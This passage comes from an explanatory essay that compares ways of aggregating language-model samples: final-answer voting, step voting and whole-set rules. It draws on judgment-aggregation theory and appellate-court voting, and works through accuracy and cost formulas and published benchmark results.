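Wrong answers match much more often when the question comes with a short list of options. Althoubi reports figures for the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning switched on. On AIME, a set of competition problems with open-ended answers, two wrong answers to the same problem matched with probability 0.263. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the probability was 0.771. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give only about 0.333, so the model chooses some wrong options more often than others.

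This can make voting harmful on individual questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled two small models without reasoning training 64 times on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Voting over 64 samples made a correct answer less likely than taking a single sample on 56.6 percent of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7 percent for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2 to 36.9 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 percent for Llama, because the gains were rarer but larger. Voting can lower accuracy by at most 20 points on a question the model gets right 20 percent of the time, but can raise it by 60 points on one the model gets right 40 percent of the time.

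Wrong answers can also win the vote on open-ended questions. Li and Long found that wrong answers outvoted the correct one on more than a quarter of the MATH-500 problems, both for gpt-4.1-mini and for a small Qwen model. Drawing more samples does not help with such problems. Bay and Yearick point out that voting accuracy levels off at the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct, and that the vote usually settles within a few dozen samples. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites an argument that varying the prompt may not help either, because the errors remain just as correlated.

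Stronger models reduce the problem by making fewer errors. Althoubi counted the problems on which fewer than half of a model's usable samples were correct, because on these the spread of the errors can decide the vote. Averaged over both Qwen3 models and five benchmarks, the share of such problems fell from 36.9 percent with reasoning off to 13.6 percent with reasoning on. On problems that a model mostly got right, the vote was almost never wrong.

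### Giving some answers more weight

Recent work has mostly kept the vote on final answers and tried to improve it. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compares two ways of using the same confidence score on the same sets of 256 samples. Weighting votes by confidence produced 79.6 percent accuracy, while returning the answer of the single most confident sample produced 73.9 percent. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) attributes a similar gap to errors cancelling out in a vote, which a method that picks one response cannot exploit. Althoubi found that confidence weights did not beat an equal vote, so most of the advantage probably comes from counting many answers rather than from weighting them.

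Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, found a more useful signal by cutting off each sample's reasoning after 75 percent of its length and having the model write the rest again. If the new ending reaches the same answer, that answer gets a weight of 1. Otherwise, the old and new answers each get a smaller weight, which is 1/8 in the version that helped most on hard problems. The system returns the answer with the highest total weight.

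The method relies on correct answers being easier to reproduce than wrong ones. Iwase and colleagues tested this on five open reasoning models: GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Nemotron3-30B and Nemotron2-9B from Nvidia, and Ministral3-14B from Mistral. They used one benchmark of olympiad-level science problems (FrontierScience-Olympiad) and three of competition mathematics (AIME 2025, Brumo 2025 and HMMT February 2026). Correct answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, 66.0 percent of correct answers reappeared, compared with 22.3 percent of wrong ones. The gap was smallest for Nemotron2-9B on the same benchmark, at 45.0 percent compared with 37.5 percent.

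These reproduction rates can rescue a correct answer that most samples reject, even on a yes-or-no question. Let π be the share of samples that are correct, and let r_C and r_W be the rates at which correct and wrong answers reappear. If a sample's two endings disagree, it gives equal weight to "yes" and "no", so it has no effect on the result. Only the reproduced answers matter, and the correct one wins in the long run if πr_C > (1 − π)r_W, or equivalently

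π > r_W / (r_C + r_W).

An equal vote needs π > 1/2. With rates of 66.0 and 22.3 percent, the threshold would fall to about 25 percent. (Those rates come from the science benchmark and not from yes-or-no questions, so this is only an illustration.)

Iwase and colleagues then measured how many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates, each method needed to reach 99 percent of the improvement that an equal vote makes over a single sample once more votes stop helping. Prefix consistency needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than the equal vote, and up to 21 times fewer. With GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, voting raised accuracy from 33.8 to about 50 percent, and prefix consistency reached that level with roughly a twentieth of the tokens. It saved few or no tokens for Nemotron3-30B on two of the mathematics benchmarks, where an equal vote improved less on a single sample.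 On AIME 2025 it needed more tokens than the equal vote.

Althoubi's negative result covers only signals computed from the original samples, so it does not apply to prefix consistency. Prefix consistency uses the written reasoning, but it compares each sample only with its own new ending, so it does not need to match steps across samples. It is still a vote on answers, and the answers can improve without the reasoning improving.

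### Why judges vote on outcomes

Judges have faced the same choice for much longer, and they have mostly voted on the outcome. Rogers (1996), in *"Issue Voting" by Multimember Appellate Courts*, describes more than 150 US Supreme Court cases in which a justice could have deferred to the majority on one issue and so voted against the result of their own reasoning. Only two justices had done so, both in a 1971 case, before Justices White and Kennedy cast deciding votes this way in *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas* and *Arizona v. Fulminante*. Rogers objected that the Court, by issuing opinions, claims to consist of reasoned decision makers, and that such votes undermine this claim.

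A step vote treats samples much as Rogers thought judges should not treat themselves. In the warranty case, it combines Sample 1's finding on the dates with Sample 2's finding on the defect and reaches a conclusion that contradicts both samples' final answers. The parallel is imperfect because a judge owes the parties a reasoned decision and a sample has no such duty. Still, every vote for a final answer comes with a complete line of reasoning, whereas a step vote can reach an answer through a combination of steps that appears in no sample.

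*More votes, more irrationality* (2019), an article in the *American Journal of Jurisprudence*, also argues for voting on the outcome, though many scholars prefer voting on reasons. It gives a pragmatist argument and analyzes the paradox with tools such as the burden of proof.

The burden of proof makes the contract verdict look less strange. If the claimant has to establish both a valid contract and a breach, a judge who is unconvinced of either must find for the defendant. Two of the three judges are unconvinced, so the claimant has failed to persuade the court, and it doesn't matter that their doubts differ. The same reasoning applies to the warranty case if the customer has to prove both conditions. It fits less well if the company has to establish a ground for refusing, because two of the three samples find some ground but no ground has more than one vote.

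### An answer without agreed reasons

The main objection to voting on final answers is that the system can adopt an answer without any agreed reasons for it. In the legal debate, *Issues and Outcomes, Guidance, and Indeterminacy* (Post and Salop, 1996) defended voting on issues against Rogers, arguing that outcome voting gives limited guidance and makes the law incoherent. A later court would learn that the defendant in the contract case won, but not whether such an agreement is valid or such behavior is a breach.

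A developer can often tell in advance which answers are open to this objection. When all the conditions must hold, as in the warranty case, a majority that votes yes always agrees on the reasons, but a majority that votes no may not. When any one condition is enough, as with the time clock, only a majority that votes yes may disagree on the reasons.

The objection has little force in the many uses where nobody will rely on the reasoning steps afterward, because agreement on them would add nothing. Someone who wants to know how many tiles to buy needs the number 24, not an agreed value of x. A program that sorts incoming mail needs only a label for each message, and a programmer whose code passes a good set of tests may not care how the model arrived at it.

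A refused warranty claim is different, because the customer may want to contest it. A dated receipt showing that the fault appeared in time would change Sample 2's answer to yes, making the vote two to one in favor of paying. An engineer's report confirming a manufacturing defect would change Sample 1's answer, with the same result. A company that kept only the final answers could not tell the customer that either document would reverse the decision.

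## The case for voting on each step

A company that used a step vote for the warranty claim could explain that it was paying because majorities found that the fault appeared within the warranty period and that it was a manufacturing defect. Anyone who disagreed could dispute a specific finding.

Step voting may also improve accuracy. An early mistake usually makes the steps that depend on it wrong too, and a vote can correct the mistake before later steps use it. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, a sample gets each one right with probability 0.99, and a single wrong step ruins the result. A complete sample is then right about 0.004 percent of the time, so a final-answer vote over 40 samples would almost never include a correct answer. Taking the majority of three independent votes at each step raises the accuracy per step to 99.97 percent, and the chance of getting all 1,000 right to about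 74 percent. This uses about as much compute as three complete samples.

Real systems lose accuracy in roughly this way. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of model-based agents on long tasks, found that the success rate falls geometrically with the number of steps, at a rate that depends on reliability per step. Larger models are more reliable per step, but their reliability levels off well below 100% on any non-trivial task.

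### Matching steps across finished samples

Some systems collect complete samples, look for steps that several of them share, and build an answer from those steps. Others vote on one step, fix the winner, and only then ask the model for the next step. In this second kind of system, each response covers a single step and takes the earlier winners as given, so no sample contains a full judgment set and there are no individual final answers for the result to contradict. The same model might still have reached a different answer in most complete samples, but the system cannot detect that conflict.

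*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CRAFT, a system that works with finished samples. It draws five, finds the terms that recur across them, and deletes steps with unusual vocabulary. A model then turns each sample into a graph whose nodes are steps and whose links are logical relations. CRAFT averages the weight of each link over the five samples, counting zero for a sample that lacks it, and drops links that average below 0.3. Finally, the model writes a new chain of reasoning by following the remaining links.

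This is looser than a majority vote. A link that appears in only two of the five samples can have an average weight of up to 0.4, which is enough for it to be kept. A strict majority rule would be hard to justify here anyway, because a step's absence from a sample is not necessarily a vote against it.

CRAFT was more accurate than all twelve alternatives in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite to 73.4 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for a final-answer vote. But agreement among samples explains only part of these gains. When Ling and colleagues ran CRAFT on a single sample, with no others to compare it to, accuracy fell by at most 6.1 points, and by only 1.8 points for Gemini on OlympiadBench. Most of Gemini's improvement on that benchmark probably comes from making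 the model rewrite its reasoning from an outline. They also warn that CRAFT can amplify an error when many samples share the same wrong reasoning.

*Stepwise Self-Consistent Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier method that falls between the two approaches. The system generates several chains, finds intermediate results they share, and continues the reasoning from there.

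The case for voting on each step assumes that good solutions have steps in common. *ConsensusBench* (Yan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that they do, at least in mathematics. It uses solutions from five models, keeping only those with the correct final answer and requiring at least three per problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then extracted the intermediate results that the solutions shared. The dataset has 5,577 problems, with an average of 6.8 shared results each. GPT-5.2 was instructed to look for shared results, so it may have overcounted them.

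ConsensusBench uses known answers to decide which samples to trust, and then uses those samples to decide which steps matter, rather than voting on steps to find an answer. This removes the cases most dangerous for a step vote, in which most samples share a wrong step and reach a wrong answer. A system facing a new question cannot do the same because it has no answer key.

The shared results carry some information about whether a solution is right. Correct solutions contained 30.5 percentage points more of them than incorrect ones for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 16.7 points more for DeepSeek-V4-pro, which played no part in building the dataset. Yan and colleagues also used the shared results as a training reward. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 70.6 percent on MATH-500 after training that rewarded only final answers, and 77.6 percent after training that rewarded shared results first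 and final answers later. But with a different training algorithm, the same schedule lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 92.1 to 83.0 percent.

### One step at a time

The most impressive result for step voting comes from MAKER, a system introduced in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). MAKER asks the model for one step per call, never a complete solution, and repeats the call until one proposed step has k more votes than any other. It discards suspect responses without counting them.

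They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In each call, the model receives a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Two responses count as votes for the same candidate only if they match exactly. Once a candidate wins, the system puts its position into the next prompt and drops the text that produced it.

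MAKER treats a response as suspect if it is too long or breaks the required format. Meyerson and colleagues found that badly formatted responses, which many developers would try to repair, often came from confused reasoning. Responses longer than about 700 tokens had an error rate of around 10 percent, compared with roughly 0.1 percent for shorter ones.

**The success formula.** Suppose samples are independent, and each proposes the correct step with probability p and one particular wrong step with probability 1 − p. (This is the worst case, because every error supports the same rival.) Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct step k votes ahead. Changing every correct vote to a wrong one, and every wrong vote to a correct one, gives a sequence that ends with the wrong step k votes ahead. The original has k more correct votes than wrong ones, so the probability of the reversed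 sequence is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times that of the original. Since this is true of every such sequence,

P(wrong step wins) / P(correct step wins) = ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ.

The two probabilities add up to 1, which gives

P(correct step wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For a task with s steps, all with the same p,

P(every step correct) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With p = 0.99, raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong answer about 99 times less likely to win. Over the 1,048,575 steps of the 20-disk puzzle, the chance of making no mistakes is 34 percent with a required lead of three votes and 98.9 percent with a lead of four.

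To succeed with probability at least t, the system needs

k ≥ ln(t^(−1/s) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p).

When s is large, t^(−1/s) − 1 is close to −ln(t)/s, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of s. At p = 0.99, making a task 99 times as long raises the required lead by one vote.

**The cost formula.** Each vote raises the correct step's lead by one with probability p and lowers it by one with probability 1 − p, so the lead grows by 2p − 1 per vote on average. It nearly always ends at k, which takes about k/(2p − 1) votes. If one response costs c, then

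total cost ≈ c·s·k / (2p − 1).

Because k grows with ln s, the total grows with s ln s, only slightly faster than the length of the task. If a share v of responses passes the filter for suspect ones, the total is 1/v times as high.

Now suppose each call handles m steps, and a vote counts only if the whole sequence of m steps matches. A sample gives the correct sequence with probability pᵐ. Its strongest rival has one particular mistake, with probability (1 − p)pᵐ⁻¹. The ratio between the two is still (1 − p)/p, so each vote still needs about the same lead. But only a share pᵐ + (1 − p)pᵐ⁻¹ = pᵐ⁻¹ of the samples support either candidate, and the system pays for the rest without learning anything from them. Each sample costs cm and there are s/m votes to hold, so

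total cost ≈ c·s·k / (pᵐ⁻¹(2p − 1)).

The cost therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps per call. At p = 0.99, handling 100 steps per call costs about 2.7 times as much as handling one, and handling 1,000 costs about 23,000 times as much.

That comparison makes final-answer voting look worse than it is, because the formula requires samples to agree on every step, whereas a final-answer vote also counts samples that reach the same answer by another route. This matters a great deal for the tiled floor, where the correct samples used two different routes, but hardly at all for the Towers of Hanoi, where the prompt prescribes the route.

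Meyerson and colleagues first measured several models' error rates on a random selection of steps and used those rates to project each model's cost. They chose OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, and set k = 3. It completed all 1,048,575 steps of the 20-disk puzzle without an error. Leading reasoning models of the time had failed beyond about six disks when they wrote out the whole solution in one response.

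The samples' errors were mostly independent, as the formulas assume. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, the model got no step wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspect responses had only a small effect on the average error rate, but it also removed some of these shared errors, which was more useful.

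The run tested only whether the model could carry out a plan, since every prompt included the strategy. A short program could have solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues defend this setup as a way to study execution separately from planning, but they acknowledge that their method needs a task that divides into steps the model will usually get right.

### Steps that the model usually gets wrong

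As with final answers, voting on a step lowers accuracy if the correct step has a probability below one half and all the errors match. If that probability is 40 percent, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of choosing the correct step to 23 percent, and requiring a lead of ten reduces it to less than 2 percent.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which n red and n blue checkers on a row of 2n + 1 cells must swap sides by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so n = 13 requires only 195, compared with MAKER's million. The prompt again contained the strategy, and the model made one move per call.

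Most steps caused almost no errors. But OpenAI's o4-mini got a few of them wrong more than half the time once n reached 12, and so did GPT-5.2 at n = 15. Their usual mistake was miscounting a long row of identical checkers when writing down the new position. On its hardest steps, o4-mini tended to leave out a checker, while GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Samples that miscount in the same way vote for the same wrong position, and every later step starts from it.

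Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, also called LEAD, is to look ahead. The system normally begins with n votes on the next step and accepts the result if they are unanimous. If they are not, the model writes eight steps at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The system discards any sequence that contradicts a step it has already accepted. Each remaining sequence counts as one vote on the disputed step, and voting continues until one candidate leads by three.

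The table gives the percentage of attempts that solved the whole puzzle. The step vote also required a lead of three.

| Model | n | No voting | Step vote | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
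| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 14 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 15 | 0 | 94 | 96 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 16 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Step voting could be very effective. It raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 4 to 96 percent on a puzzle with n = 16. But on a shorter puzzle, with n = 15, the same model failed every time, with or without step voting. A single step that the model usually gets wrong matters more than the length of the task, and an average error rate can hide such a step.

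Looking ahead helps because a step can be harder when the model starts from it than when it gets there from earlier steps. GPT-5.2 got its hardest step at n = 15 right in 50 percent of the sequences that began there, 74 percent of those that began one step earlier, and all of those that began two steps earlier, so isolating the step contributed to the errors. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* likewise found that limiting an agent's context made success fall faster. But isolated steps were more reliable than longer stretches in most of Pushkin and Abbé's tests. The main exception was GPT-5.2 on larger puzzles. How much context a step needs probably depends on the model and the task.

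If the first votes all agree on a wrong step, LEAD accepts that step without looking ahead. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 at n = 17 that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first votes from 17 to 70. LEAD then used about 21 times as many tokens as the step vote. For o4-mini at n = 13, LEAD used less than five times as many.

They also found that different models had trouble with largely different steps. They did not test a vote among several models, but it might get a step right even when one of the models has trouble with it.

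### Choosing the steps

Most questions, unlike the two puzzles, don't come already divided into steps. List and Pettit accept that a group can avoid inconsistency by voting on premises and deriving the rest, but point out that there is "no independent mark of priority" that shows which propositions are the premises. They do require the premises to be logically independent, meaning that any combination of verdicts on them is possible. Otherwise majorities on the premises could contradict one another. If the premises also settle everything else on the agenda, and no vote ties, the result is always complete and consistent. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) describes this guarantee as a practical advantage.

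Several sets of premises can meet these requirements and still give different answers. In the example of the employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise for a safety device, suppose the company combines two of their three questions into one and asks whether the device would prevent a serious danger.

| | Serious danger? | Device works? | Bearable loss? | Device would prevent a serious danger? |
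|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

The same voters, with the same opinions, approve the sacrifice when they vote on the three original questions but reject it when they vote on the combined question and on whether the loss is bearable.

Splitting a condition into parts that must all hold can only make a yes more likely, and splitting a ground into alternatives can only make it less likely. A developer can therefore tilt the result while writing the prompt, perhaps without realizing it. Switching from a final-answer vote to a step vote shifts the result in the same way, because the final-answer vote is the extreme case in which the developer combines all the conditions into one question.

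It is also debatable whether the premises should always settle the conclusion. As List and Pettit note, some people may find a compound claim easier to judge than its parts, and would rather revise a premise than accept an unlikely conclusion. An accountant may be sure that a total is wrong before knowing which entry caused the error. A strict step vote can't use that knowledge, because the conclusion never counts against a premise.

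One response is to vote on the decomposition too. In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues had a model propose ways of dividing a task into two simpler ones, and used further calls to vote among the proposals. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, but in arithmetic every valid decomposition leads to the same answer if the steps are right. The employees' case is harder because the answers differ even when the system records every vote correctly.

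The problem is smaller when someone else has already fixed the premises. List and Pettit give the example of a promotions committee that has to decide whether a candidate is qualified, has enough experience and is likely to work well with colleagues. Contract law fixes the premises for the three judges, and the warranty terms fix them for the company. A developer who writes one question for each condition in the terms is following the document that the customer agreed to, so the choice of questions is much easier to defend than if it came from personal preference.

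### Votes on grading criteria

Automated grading is a common use of premises fixed in advance. A developer gives model judges a rubric, a list of criteria, and asks whether a piece of work meets each one. In *AsymmetryZero* (2026), a framework for turning experts' preferences into tests, a criterion passes if more than half of the judges accept it. Let v̂ᵢ equal 1 if criterion i passes and 0 otherwise, and let wᵢ be its weight. The work passes if

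Σᵢ wᵢv̂ᵢ ≥ τ,

where τ is the pass mark. This is a step vote, with the scoring rule as the link between the steps and the answer.

*DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark for legal consultation, reverses this order by turning each judge's verdicts into a score and then taking the median of the scores. Like the court's two methods, the two orders can give different results. Suppose there are two criteria, each worth half a point, and the pass mark is one point. Judge 1 accepts only the first criterion, Judge 2 accepts only the second, and Judge 3 accepts both. Each criterion has a majority, so the work passes with one point under AsymmetryZero's method. But the judges' scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the median is 0.5 and the work fails.

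*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the verdicts on them fixed while changing how the verdicts were combined into a score. Neither different weights nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved the results. The experiment did not compare voting before scoring with scoring before voting, but it suggests that developers should spend more time choosing the criteria than deciding how to combine them.

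Repeated votes on a single criterion help, but most of the improvement comes within the first three to five votes. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, which compared model verdicts with human labels on research reports and records of coding agents at work. Further votes could not correct errors that a model made consistently, which was also the problem with the hard steps in Checkers Jumping. The results also support asking about one criterion at a time. When a single call covered four or five criteria about a coding record, every model tested became less accurate, often by more than ten points. For research reports, the effect was small and mixed.

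Combining different models may help less here than Pushkin and Abbé's results suggest. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0 percent of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if errors were independent. Judges from different developers can evidently share a mistake about a criterion, even if they miscount checkers in different places.

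Rao and Callison-Burch also compared judging one criterion at a time with reading the whole rubric at once, but both methods produced a verdict on every criterion. None of these studies compares a majority vote on each criterion with a majority vote on the same judges' overall verdicts, using human grades to decide which is right. The comparison would not be difficult, because AsymmetryZero already records which criteria passed and where the judges disagreed. A developer would mainly need to work out each judge's overall pass or fail verdict and have people grade the same work as a whole.

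## The case for choosing one consistent set of judgments as a whole

When majorities contradict one another, voting on the steps always overrides the majority on the final answer, however large it is, and voting on the final answer always disregards the majorities on the steps. A system can instead list the consistent sets of judgments, compare each with the samples' judgments, and adopt the one that fits best. This still overrides some majority, but which one depends on the votes instead of being fixed in advance.

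Consistency matters most when a system has to report both its findings and its decision. A company can't write to a customer that both conditions for a repair are met and then, in the same letter, refuse to pay. Some of the rules Dietrich and List compare don't divide the agenda into premises and conclusions. Of these, only three kinds always give consistent results on connected questions. One always copies the same voter, which wastes the other samples, and the other two are whole-set rules.

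### The most common set and the closest set

The simpler rule adopts the complete judgment set that the largest number of samples share. The *distance rule* instead looks for the consistent set with the fewest total disagreements with the samples. If d(A, B) is the number of propositions on which sets A and B give different verdicts, counting a proposition and its negation once, the rule picks the consistent set A that minimizes

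d(A, A₁) + d(A, A₂) + … + d(A, Aₙ).

Suppose the company draws seven samples about a warranty claim, where P means "the fault appeared in time" and Q means "it was a manufacturing defect". Only four judgment sets are consistent. The table shows the distance of each from the three sets found in the samples, and its total distance for two different groups of samples.

| Candidate set | From "accept all" | From "P only" | From "Q only" | Total when 3, 2 and 2 samples hold these sets | Total when 2, 3 and 2 do |
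|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| P only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| Q only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Reject all | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11 |

With three samples accepting everything, two accepting only P and two accepting only Q, the distance rule selects "accept all". The company pays, although four of the seven samples reject coverage. If one of the three samples that accept everything switches to "P only", the rule selects "P only" and the company refuses, even though a majority of four samples found a manufacturing defect. In both cases, the distance rule selects the most common set. The company would pay in both cases if the vote were on steps, and refuse in both if it were on final answers.

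The result changes because the narrowest majority is on a different question in each group. Following every majority would give the fewest disagreements, seven in each group, but the resulting set is inconsistent. Reversing a majority verdict adds its winning margin to the total. In the group of three, two and two, the majority against coverage is four to three, so reversing it adds only one disagreement, while reversing P or Q adds three. In the other group, Q has the narrowest majority. When a single conclusion depends on several conditions, the distance rule therefore reverses either the majority against the conclusion or the weakest majority for a condition, whichever is narrower.

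The distance rule can also be less sensitive to the choice of premises. Merging two of the three questions about the safety device changes the result of a step vote, but the distance rule rejects the sacrifice either way. With three questions, each employee's own set of judgments has a total distance of 4, while accepting everything has a total distance of 6, so the employees' sets tie for first place, and all of them reject the sacrifice. With the merged question, the majority judgments are already consistent, so the rule selects them, and they also reject the sacrifice.

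### When whole-set rules disagree

The most common set of judgments can be a poor summary of the votes. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* gives an example with 17 voters and five propositions, one of which, T, is logically unconnected to the others.

| | P and R | P and S | Q | P and Q | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 voters | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 voters | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
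| 7 voters | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Most common set | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Closest set | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Largest majorities first | no | no | yes | no | yes |

The majority verdicts are inconsistent because "P and R" implies P, and P and Q together imply "P and Q". This conflict does not involve T, which voters accept ten to seven. Choosing the most common set still means rejecting T, because the seven voters who share that set reject it.

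The last row comes from the *ranked agenda rule*, which goes through the majority verdicts from largest to smallest and accepts each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. It keeps the 11-to-6 majority against "P and Q" and reverses two 10-to-7 majorities. The distance rule instead reverses the 11-to-6 majority, which adds five disagreements, because reversing the other two would add six. Both results are defensible, but the ranked agenda rule returns a set that none of the 17 voters holds, which may be a problem if someone later asks for a complete line of reasoning behind it.

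The most common set also becomes hard to identify on long agendas. If a sample judges each of 50 independent steps correctly with probability 0.9, it gets all 50 right only about 0.5 percent of the time. In roughly 96 percent of groups of 40 such samples, no two samples would give the same complete set, so every set would tie with one vote, although the correct judgment on each step would get about 36. The distance rule avoids this problem because it uses the votes on each step.

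*Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) describes the same problem for ordinary answers, where two voters are less likely to agree as the number of possible answers grows. In a test on 1,500 clinical cases with more than 100 possible diseases, a majority vote among 20 voters was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. A long agenda makes the problem worse, because each additional independent yes-or-no step doubles the number of possible judgment sets.

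### Ties and measures of distance

Neither whole-set rule picks a single set in the original contract case. Each judge's set differs from each of the others in two verdicts, so all three have a total distance of 4, while "reject all" has a total distance of 5. Each judge's set also has one vote, so there is no most common set. Two of the tied sets find for the defendant, but using that to break the tie would amount to a final-answer vote.

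A developer could break ties by ranking all the judgment sets in advance, but the *Introductory Course* points out that the number of sets can grow exponentially with the size of the agenda. Ranking the individual propositions is easier but may leave some ties unbroken.

Because of the tie, the wording of the prompt can easily change the result. Suppose the company asks its three original samples about coverage twice, in different words. The two sets of judgments against payment then have a total distance of 5 and the set for payment has 6, so the company refuses. If it instead asks about each condition twice and about coverage once, the set for payment has a total of 6 and the others have 7, so the company pays. The samples' judgments are the same in both cases, but the distance rule counts a question each time it is asked.

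The *geodesic distance*, which the *Introductory Course* also describes, avoids this problem. A judgment set lies between two others if it contains every verdict on which they agree. Two sets are at distance 1 if no other consistent set lies between them. Otherwise, their distance is the smallest number of distance-1 steps needed to get from one to the other. "Accept all" and "P only" are at distance 1, although they differ on two verdicts, because when P is accepted, changing the verdict on Q also changes the verdict on coverage. "P only" and "Q only" are at distance 2, because "reject all" lies between them. Repeating a question doesn't change the distances, because it creates no new consistent sets.

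The geodesic distance breaks the judges' tie in favor of liability, with a total of 2 for Judge 3's set and 3 for each of the others. But it also changes the result for the seven samples of which two accept everything, three accept only P and two accept only Q. "Accept all" has a total of 5 and "P only" has 6, so the company pays. Two reasonable measures of distance thus give opposite answers for the same votes, and the *Introductory Course* treats the choice between measures as an open question. This weakens the claim that which majority loses depends on the votes, because it can also depend on the developer's choice of measure.

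### Votes on other questions, and the cost of computing

Under the distance rule, the verdict on one proposition can depend on votes about another. For example, the rule selected "P only" for the seven samples. If the two samples that accept only Q also accepted P, Q would still have four of the seven votes, but the rule would accept Q. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) describes this kind of dependence as holistic. The paper studies how to combine rival interpretations of vague words, which involves the same mathematics.

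If samples don't vote strategically, a developer has little reason to stop votes on one question from affecting the result on another. But the result can be awkward to explain. A customer may ask why the company found no manufacturing defect when most of its samples found one, and the company can only answer that finding no defect fitted better with the votes on other questions.

The distance rule can also be slow to compute. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* proves that supermajority votes and the standard step vote take time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The distance rule belongs to a much harder class, "parallel access to NP". NP contains yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check, and a problem in the harder class may require the answers to many NP problems at once. No known algorithm solves every problem in the harder class quickly.

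In practice, the amount of computation depends on the agenda. For the warranty claim, comparing three margins is enough. With 20 independent conditions, there are about a million combinations, which a computer can check one by one, but with 60 there are more than a billion billion.

A faster method is to consider only the sets that the samples gave and pick the one with the smallest total distance from the others. With 40 samples, this takes 780 comparisons. The chosen set's total distance is at most twice that of the best consistent set. Let A* be the closest consistent set overall, with total distance D from the n samples. The distance between samples i and j is at most the distance from i to A* plus the distance from A* to j. Adding this up over all ordered pairs gives at most 2nD, so the average sample has a total distance of at most 2D, and the chosen sample's total is no larger than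 the average. The chosen set also comes with the written reasoning of a sample that gave it.

### Leaving some questions open

A system can also avoid contradictions by requiring a supermajority, accepting a proposition only if it gets more than (k − 1)/k of the votes, where k is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set. In the contract case the threshold is two thirds, and no proposition gets more than that, so the court decides nothing.

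With seven samples, a proposition needs five votes. If three samples accept everything, two accept only P and two accept only Q, both P and Q pass, but there is no verdict on coverage. If two accept everything, three accept only P and two accept only Q, P and the denial of coverage both pass. Together they imply that there was no manufacturing defect, but that conclusion falls short of five votes. List and colleagues note that a supermajority rule avoids such gaps in general only if it requires unanimity. Unanimity is hard to reach with many samples. Even if a model accepts a step 99 percent of the time, 40 independent samples all accept it only about two thirds of the time.

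The system can fill these gaps without requiring unanimity. The accepted propositions are always consistent, so it can safely add whatever follows from them. It would then pay in the first group of seven samples and refuse in the second, as the distance rule does, and leave the contract case undecided.

Leaving a question open is useful if someone else can answer it. The company could have an employee read the letters whenever the samples don't settle a claim. But the threshold rises with the number of conditions, so the employee may have to do most of the work when the argument is long.

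### Averaging probabilities

If samples give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, their averages never contradict one another. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three people judge whether an aging population is straining health care and pensions (A) and whether new immigration policies are needed to attract skilled workers (B).

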